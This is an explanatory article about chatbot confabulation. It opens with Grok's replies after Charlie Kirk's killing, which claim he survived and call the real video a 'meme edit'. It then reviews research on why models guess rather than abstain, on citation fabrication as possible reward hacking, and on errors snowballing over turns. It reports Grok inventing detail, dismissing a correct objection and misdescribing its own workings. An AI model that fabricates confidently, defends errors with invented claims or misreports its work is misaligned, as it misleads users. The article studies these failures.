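# How reliable is Grok when asked to go deeper? Confabulation and overconfident elaboration in chatbots

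## What happens when a user asks Grok to go deeper?

Grok is a chatbot from SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded as xAI. It is available in its own app, on the web and on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it will expand on an answer whenever a user asks, and some of the detail it adds is invented but stated as confidently as the rest. This is usually called confabulation, which means filling a gap in the model's information with a fluent, specific statement that is false or unsupported, without intent to deceive. An exchange on X in September 2025 is a clear case, because the invention grew over three public replies.

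On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative American activist, at an event in Utah, and videos of the shooting soon spread on X. Users there can get a public answer from Grok by tagging its account, @grok, in a post, and one asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok treated the question as a joke about a comedy roast. According to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, it replied that "Charlie Kirk takes the roast in stride with a laugh", and then, "Yes, he survives this one easily."

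Another user objected that Kirk had taken a bullet in the neck. Grok answered that the clip was "a meme video with edited effects" and "not a real event". The footage was real, so Grok had dismissed a correct objection by making a new, false claim about how the video was made.

When another user pressed the point, Grok added details. It wrote that Kirk was debating and that effects made it look as though a shot had hit him "mid-sentence for comedic effect", then continued, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever." The first reply had made one important false claim, that Kirk survived. By the third, Grok had added an editing technique, a comic purpose and a report on Kirk's present health. The detail about debating was true, since Kirk had been taking questions from the audience, and it probably made the rest easier to believe.

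Grok gave much the same account in other threads that day. In one, it noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, but still described the matter as a "meme", apparently satire about reactions to political violence. By the next morning its replies accepted that Kirk was dead, but they still referred to the "meme video" that Grok had made up to defend its false claim, now calling it "unrelated".

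CBS News identified a dozen instances of Grok saying that Kirk was alive the day after his death, and ten posts in which it named the wrong man as the suspect. Other replies gave a false date for the killing or called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. These counts include only what reporters found, and without a total number of replies, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. That total would be large. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and Grok answered about 62% of such requests over the three months of their study. At that volume, a dozen bad replies could be a rare fault or a small sample of a common one.

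CBS News also found errors by other AI tools. The X bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, had described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario", and Google's AI summary had wrongly identified a bystander as the person the FBI was looking for.

### The products and versions called Grok

xAI, the company that makes Grok, changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It sells several products under the name Grok, and they behave differently enough that a result from one may not hold for another.

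Grok's mobile app, grok.com and X all offer private chats, where one user asks a question, reads the reply and asks again. The @grok account answers in public threads, where several people may be arguing and the person who challenges a reply is often not the one who prompted it, as happened in the Kirk exchange. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of their sample of 41,735 public interactions as fact-checking, and found such requests more common deep in a thread than at its start.

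Public tagging of Grok on X began in March 2025. At the time, Grok told users they could continue a conversation by replying again, without another tag. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* tested this and got no second answer. This was a single try on one afternoon with a new feature, but it is a small early example of Grok describing its own workings in a way that a user could not reproduce.

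Developers use Grok through an API, which lets their own software exchange text with the model. Real Python, a site for programmers, explains that the model can then search the web or X only if the developer includes those tools in the request. In the version on X, Grok itself decides whether to search, according to X. Two people can therefore ask Grok the same question and get one answer based on documents it has just retrieved and another based only on its training.

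A chatbot's version matters as much as which product it is. Grok 4 was the current model when Kirk died. Grok 4.5 followed in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. The latest release, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had entered one of the last stages of training (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*). In early December it was rumoured to launch on the 9th, but Schock (2026, *Grok 4.8*) found no official date.

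SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the model as better at verifying its own work. That may well be true of the long coding and office tasks that dominate its published benchmarks, but none of those benchmarks separately measures what happens to a factual answer when a user asks for more. SpaceXAI offers Grok 4.7 through the API and two coding products, Cursor and Grok Build, but the announcement doesn't specify which model runs the @grok account. Evidence from 2025 may therefore be out of date for today's Grok, and people outside the company can't easily tell by how much.

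### How a language model writes a reply

Underneath each of these products is a large language model, a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If c is the text the model starts from and the reply consists of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

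P(reply) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Truth affects these probabilities only to the extent that training has made true continuations more probable than false ones. Training has often done this, which is why chatbots are useful.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. xAI (2025) told consumers that after training the model "does not reference or access the pre-training data". When the model replies without searching, it therefore reconstructs an answer from numerical patterns and cannot consult the original text.

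Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on sample prompts paired with good answers, which need not come from people. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI used the previous model, Grok 4.5, to regenerate the sample answers and filtered out bad ones with automated checks, according to *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether the scoring favours a confident guess over an admission of ignorance has a large effect on confabulation.

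The context, c in the formula, is the text the model starts from. It begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's messages. xAI published Grok's system prompts in 2025, and the one for @grok included the line "You are extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Such a line makes sceptical-sounding text more probable, but it cannot supply a missing fact. In the Kirk thread, Grok's replies were sceptical of a genuine video. SpaceXAI last updated its public collection of prompts on 18 November 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out, so the current instructions may differ.

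Search results also go into the context, and they can mislead the model. In July 2025, xAI said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. The search turned up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the system prompt in response.

The last part of the context is the conversation itself. A language model keeps no private memory of a chat between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software sends the earlier conversation through the model again, including the model's own replies, though in a very long chat it may drop or shorten the oldest parts. Suppose a user asks who commanded a minor battle, the model gives the wrong name, and the user types "tell me more about him". The context now contains the wrong name, stated as fact, and a likely continuation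 is a birthplace, a rank and a later career for that man. Asking for more detail does not in itself make the model check the name first, though it may do so, particularly if it runs a search or if its training has rewarded rechecking earlier answers.

The Kirk replies fit this explanation but do not prove it. Each later answer agreed with and added to the one before, but Grok also produced the same "edited effects" story in separate threads. The first mistaken reply was presumably absent from the context there, so something else must have led Grok to the story. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that the model works from how likely an event is, and that if enough posts questioned Kirk's death, "it might pick up on some of that". Both explanations could be right, but only the company's records of what the model had in its context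 could show how much each contributed. X did not respond to CBS News's request for comment.

### Confabulation, lying and error

Neurologists used the word "confabulation" long before computer scientists did, to describe how patients with damaged memories give detailed and sincere accounts of things that never happened. When applied to a chatbot, the word describes only the output and implies nothing about an inner life. Calling the Kirk replies lies would require evidence that the model somehow represented Kirk as dead and asserted the opposite to mislead, and nobody has produced such evidence.

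Honest error is harder to tell apart from confabulation. A person who repeats a mistaken newspaper report makes an honest error, because the belief came from a source that was wrong. Grok did something close to this after the shooting when it repeated the name of a Canadian man whom X users had wrongly identified as the killer. The reporting found no source for the "meme edit" claim. If someone on X had called the video a meme edit first, that part of the story would be a repeated error, and only the details Grok added later would be confabulation. A reader who sees only the reply usually cannot tell which it is.

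"Hallucination" is a broader term than "confabulation". It covers any output that the model's evidence or knowledge does not support, including an inaccurate summary of a document the user supplied. xAI makes a related distinction in its advice to consumers, attributing some of Grok's mistakes to misleading material in the training data and others, which it calls "hallucinations", to the probabilistic nature of the technology. Many studies use "hallucination" in the broader sense, so their figures may include errors that are not confabulation.

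Elaboration means the new claims that a model adds when a user asks it to expand on an earlier answer. Most users who ask for it want these additions, but it matters whether the claims are grounded, meaning supported by a source that the model retrieved or received. An ungrounded claim may still be true, because models learn a great deal in training, but the reader can't see the basis for it.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are right. Grok gave no confidence figure with "he's fine and active as ever", but the wording left no room for doubt. X in effect tells users that Grok's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, warning on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

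### False claims about the world, about work and about reasons

The Kirk replies were wrong about an event, but a chatbot can also be wrong about itself. A request to go deeper invites this kind of error because users tend to ask for checking and explanation as well as facts. Suppose a user had asked Grok to look into the video properly, and it had given this invented reply: "I went through the footage frame by frame, and I concluded that it is edited because the lighting changes." The claim that the video is edited would be false. If Grok had not examined the footage frame by frame, it would also be giving a false report of its work. If the lighting had played no part in producing the answer, it would also be giving a false account of why it answered as it did. Statements about work and about reasons are both self-reports, meaning statements a model makes about its own activity.

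Each failure takes different evidence to expose. News reports and police statements can refute a claim about the world. To test a report of work, an investigator needs a log of the searches the software ran and the files it opened. An account of reasons is the hardest to test because no log records the reasons themselves. Researchers have to run experiments, such as changing the lighting in the video to see whether the answer changes.

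The failures can also occur separately. The first half of "Kirk has died, and I have just confirmed this with three news outlets" would have been true even if Grok had consulted no outlets. A reader who looked up the death and found it confirmed would have good reason to believe the first half and might easily trust the second half too, even though a news search couldn't show whether Grok had consulted any outlets.

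## Why do language models invent details instead of saying they do not know?

Chatbots often guess when they could say "I don't know", even when the user has asked them not to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

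Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that a model trained to imitate text will produce some false statements that it can't distinguish from true ones. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know in such cases, but the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

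The statistical part of the argument concerns pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. It links writing to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can use them for this task by counting a statement as valid if its probability is high enough. If a model wrote only true statements, in the same proportions as real text, this test would be very accurate. So when valid statements can't be reliably told from invalid ones, the model must also make errors in what it writes.

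To make this exact, the proof divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| standing for the number in each. Half the examples in the judging test come from real text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half come at random from E. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If J is the share of examples that it misjudges, and err is the probability that it writes an error, then

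err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements that it would classify as valid and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the statement more than twice as often as the test presents it. If it rejects a true statement, it has given too little probability to a statement that occurs in real text. A calibrated model still writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. True low-probability statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the remaining low-probability statements must be false.

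A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the test examples and δ is 0.01, it must give a wrong date at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01 of the time, or a little over 18%.

Pre-training keeps δ small. If scaling all of a model's above-threshold probabilities up or down together improved its text predictions, training would already have made that adjustment. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole statements, and a model can have it even if its answers never state a level of confidence.

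### Facts that appear only once

Language models can get spelling and grammar right in sentences they have never seen because both follow patterns. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can't work out the date if its training text didn't include it. The number of errors therefore depends on how many birthdays are missing from that text.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the training text itself. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a reader of 100 birthday notices finds that 20 are about people who appear nowhere else in the pile, roughly 20% of further notices will probably be about people the reader hasn't met yet. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this idea in 2024 to set a floor on errors, and the later work extended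 it to cover questions and "I don't know" replies. With N training examples, of which a share s are about facts that appear once, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, an s of 20% and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The floor rises towards 20% if the number of examples grows and s stays the same.

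In the theorem, the facts a model has read only once indicate how much it has not read. This does not mean that the model forgets those facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which training text repeats many times and models rarely get wrong. A user who asks for more detail tends to move the conversation from facts that many pages repeat towards facts that few record, which models are more likely to get wrong.

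The floor on hallucination applies only to models that have had no training beyond pre-training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text, but users would have no reason to mind. Post-training could in principle push a chatbot towards the same behaviour.

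### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer if the guess has any chance of being right, as even a randomly picked birthday does.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is

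p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores higher than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. A model that is 60% likely to be right gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same model would lose an average of three points by answering. It should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. At 95%, for example, it would gain an average of half a point.

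Few tests give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave none. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge marks replies out of ten, and its instructions could place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini would rank above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined most of the questions.

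Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on Grok 4, the current model when Charlie Kirk was killed. It answered 49% of the questions correctly, but its average score fell to 0.02 when they subtracted a point for each error. It must therefore have answered about 47% incorrectly and declined only about 4%. GPT-5's results were similar. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly (37%), but by the same arithmetic it answered 30% incorrectly and declined about a third.

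Grok 4 did better when the question stated the scoring rules. When declining to answer earned half a point, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, its score rose to 0.22 on the penalty scale. But at the equivalent of three- and nine-point penalties, all four models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Developers might resist safeguards against errors because they can also reduce correct answers. The researchers had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two attempts disagreed. Grok 4's errors fell from about 47% to 15%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 36%. A developer who considered only the share of correct answers would therefore keep the original version, even though it made about three times as many errors.

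OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But test scores influence which data, methods and models a company keeps. Developers sometimes also use test questions as training material, which makes the link closer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that developers also use in reinforcement learning. Any response without the correct number earns zero reward, so the model gains nothing by admitting that it can't solve a problem.

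### How raters' preferences enter training

Human judgement also shapes the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose the better of two answers, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater can easily see that an answer is detailed and confident, but would have to look up every name and date to find out that some are wrong. If raters tend to choose answers that look better informed, the chatbot learns to produce such answers whether or not the details are correct.

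Using AI judges instead of people does not remove the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), AI judges favour longer responses even when those responses contain errors, and often mark fluent but false statements as correct.

Measurements taken before and after this kind of training mostly suggest that it makes models more overconfident. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the independent researcher Dongsun Moon compared successive training stages of four small open models. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points from the previous stage.

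The change is larger for citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Naboulsi also built a reward model that used only the surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

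This suggests that the rewards caused the inventions, but doesn't prove it. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Post-training has, however, reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

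### Familiar names and missing facts

Incentives explain why models still guess after training, but not why a model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for what separates the two cases. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many components called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name.

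The team gave the models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

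The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to an existing signal.

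Later experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a similar mechanism in more detail. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress it. Claude names Michael Jordan's sport because his name triggers this suppression, but the group stays active for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, and Claude apologises that it can't answer.

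Language models can invent details when they recognize a name but do not know the fact requested. When researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude eventually declined that question too. These features are probably only part of the mechanism, because the researchers had to change them far more than they vary in normal use, and some changes did not have the expected effect.

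If the same thing happens in follow-up questions, a request to go deeper on a famous person is especially risky, because the name stays familiar enough for the model to keep answering while the facts the user wants become rarer. This would also fit a finding from HalluHard, a test of hallucination in conversation, that models guess more on obscure items than on invented ones. None of these experiments examined Grok, however. Kirk's name may well have been familiar to it, but recognising a name could not by itself produce a story about a meme edit.

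### Objections and later tests

Language models often invent references to published work, and the statistical account doesn't explain this well-known kind of confabulation. A paper's title usually appears in many places, so few references should be facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The extra errors don't contradict their theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. For the simpler facts that the theorem describes, they cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

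Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that Kalai and Vempala's original framework does not define truth separately from the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer proof separates valid statements from errors directly, but it has to assume that the training text contains no errors. Its authors expect the mistakes in real text to push error rates higher.

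Some researchers doubt that better incentives can solve the problem. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) describes language models as "coherence engines" with no built-in way to tie claims to evidence, and argues for changing the structure of the system. The two positions overlap, because even a model that can search must be rewarded for declining to answer when the search finds nothing, and right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for that.

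Xu and colleagues have proved that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Their proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a function that supplies the true answers, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains. By that definition, "I don't know" seems to count as a failure whenever an answer exists, so the proof doesn't rule out a chatbot that avoids falsehoods by declining to answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the position in its title.

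Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the test question, which has had mixed results. The four large models in their own test, including Grok 4, declined more often as t rose. Moon found no such response in twelve versions of smaller open models. Telling these models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, but with that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A model that declines often may therefore be reacting to the prompt's wording, without weighing how likely it is to be wrong.

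Language models sometimes invent details to support an answer they have already given, even when they can recognise those details as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then defended with further false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that the contents of the training text cannot fully explain why models invent details.

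## Does asking for more detail make answers less accurate?

When a user asks a chatbot for more detail, the reply usually adds both true and false claims. In most experiments, the share of correct claims falls as an answer gets longer or a conversation continues. The drop is often only a few percentage points, but with many more claims, there are also many more errors.

In an invented example, a chatbot's first answer about a historical figure makes ten atomic claims, meaning single statements that a reader can check individually. Its precision, the share of claims that are correct, is 90%, so one claim is false. The user asks for more detail, and the expanded answer makes 30 claims with a precision of 80%. The number of true claims rises from nine to 24, and the number of false claims rises from one to six.

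With 30 claims, the expanded answer would include three errors even if precision had stayed at 90%, so the drop in precision accounts for the other three. The new claims are also less accurate than the overall figure suggests. If the expanded answer repeats the original ten claims, five of the 20 new ones are false, so their precision is only 75%.

### The effect of length

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore isolated the effect of length by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people in roughly 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

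If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many true claims as a 100-word one, but eight to nine times as many false ones. For example, in a biography of about 100 words, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru served as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In a 200-word version, it wrongly dated his elevation to 2009.

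Software scored the answers by splitting them into individual claims and checking each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. Its ratings matched human checkers' ratings on 89% of 786 claims. Some of the measured decline may come from this method, because it counts a claim as false when it finds no support, and longer answers probably contain more true claims whose support is hard to find.

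### Accuracy over three turns

Follow-up questions lengthen an answer, tend to narrow the subject, and leave the chatbot's earlier replies in the context. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. A second language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, for three turns in all. The model under test is told to cite a source for every factual claim.

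An automated judge then checks the citations in the legal, research and medical conversations. It samples up to five claims from each reply, searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is fake or wrongly described, or if the source doesn't support the claim. To limit costs, the researchers score 100 conversations in each of these three fields. For coding they score all 200, and a whole reply fails if it invents a software package, a function or an installation command.

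Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand to test the judge. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 97% of references and 88% of judgements about content, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. This is good agreement for difficult material, but the claims came from only ten replies, all about research questions.

The judge's standard is strict. Its instructions for legal claims reject a reference if any stated detail, such as the year, is wrong, and treat a partly supported claim as unsupported. A claim can therefore be true and still fail. With that in mind, these are the failure rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search, as percentages of claims, or of replies for coding:

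| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The GPT-5.2 figures are for its reasoning mode, in which it writes intermediate text before answering. Search cut the failure rate sharply in research and medicine, but raised it slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in coding. Among the other models, all without search, average failure rates ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest. All the models came out in 2025, and Grok was not among them.

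Search corrected models' references much more than what they wrote about them. On research questions, it cut Claude's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one case, a model cited the paper behind the SimpleQA test for the claim that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, so the claim is wrong even though the reference is real.

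Fan and colleagues suggest that many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDFs directly from search results. Users who ask for more detail about a source are therefore asking for the part that a model is least likely to have read.

In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose over the three turns. The researchers think models were building on their own earlier mistakes, and as evidence they counted how many wrong references from the first reply came back later. On research questions, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which repeated 34 of 166. Most of the wrong references did not come back, so if earlier mistakes caused the rise, they must also have done so in less direct ways. The later questions may also have been harder, since the simulated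 user was told to ask something specific.

In coding conversations, the failure rate fell over successive turns. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and moved on to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. The scoring probably also lowered the rate, because a reply that uses fewer functions has fewer chances to include an invented one. The model could also work from code already in the conversation, whereas it has no such source when asked for more about an obscure court case.

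More reasoning helped some models but not others. On legal questions, 46.4% of GPT-5.2's claims failed with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every level, but it made more claims and cited more sources with more effort. Between low and high effort, its claims available for checking rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so failed claims rose from about 550 to 650 even though the rate fell slightly.

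### Running out of known facts

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons why longer answers are less accurate: the model may run out of facts it has learned well, build on its own errors, or handle a longer context poorly. Their evidence supported the first explanation.

One experiment kept answer length the same and changed how many topics each answer covered. In one version, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, separately, 400 words about their career. In the other, each 400-word answer gave 200 words to each topic. If length itself were the problem, the two versions should have been equally accurate. Precision was 86.0% when each answer stayed on one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. When the topics were early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%.

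The gaps are small, but they appeared for every pair of topics. They also fit the statistical account of why models guess, which predicts more errors on facts that training text rarely repeats. But the experiment doesn't show what the model had learned about each person, so the idea that it ran out of facts is still an inference from the pattern of errors.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested models at the limits of their knowledge with 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and others about works that do not exist. One asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which the researchers made up. Models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, and were more likely to give false answers when it was real. Fan and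 colleagues suspect that the training text contains enough about an obscure work for a model to attempt a guess, but too little for the guess to be reliable.

A user who keeps asking about a real but little-known person is in roughly that position. Models also declined far more often on these short questions than in the main test, where answers were long and open-ended, and a user who asks for more detail is asking for a long answer.

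### Building on earlier errors

Early evidence that models build on their own mistakes came from yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 of them, about prime numbers, American senators and flight connections, to ChatGPT and GPT-4. More than 95% of the time, each model began with a direct yes or no before doing any of the necessary work, then gave reasons to support that answer. The study also showed that the models could often recognise their own false justifications.

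GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this by stating that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685, and in a separate chat GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. In another case, it wrote that Senator John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale alone, it named Bowdoin College. In both cases, GPT-4 could produce better information but did not use it after giving a wrong answer.

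Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of those on the prime number questions. But when a model still got the answer wrong, a false step early in its reasoning usually led to others. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, it made at least one supporting claim that it could identify as false when given that claim separately.

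Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that errors can also spread from one turn to the next. Their task needed no outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and steps do not affect each other, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is

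P(no mistakes) = pᵗ

At p = 0.99, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half after 69 steps. The open model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes as well as the first one.

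To find the cause, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. Larger models did better with a long history of correct answers, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the way models predict likely text, since a conversation full of mistakes would plausibly continue with more of them.

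Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning traces, the text they wrote before answering, did not refer to those answers. Grok 4 appears only in a different part of the study, which measured how many additions a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. It completed 384, compared with 2,176 for GPT-5 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result doesn't show whether Grok's earlier errors affect its later answers.

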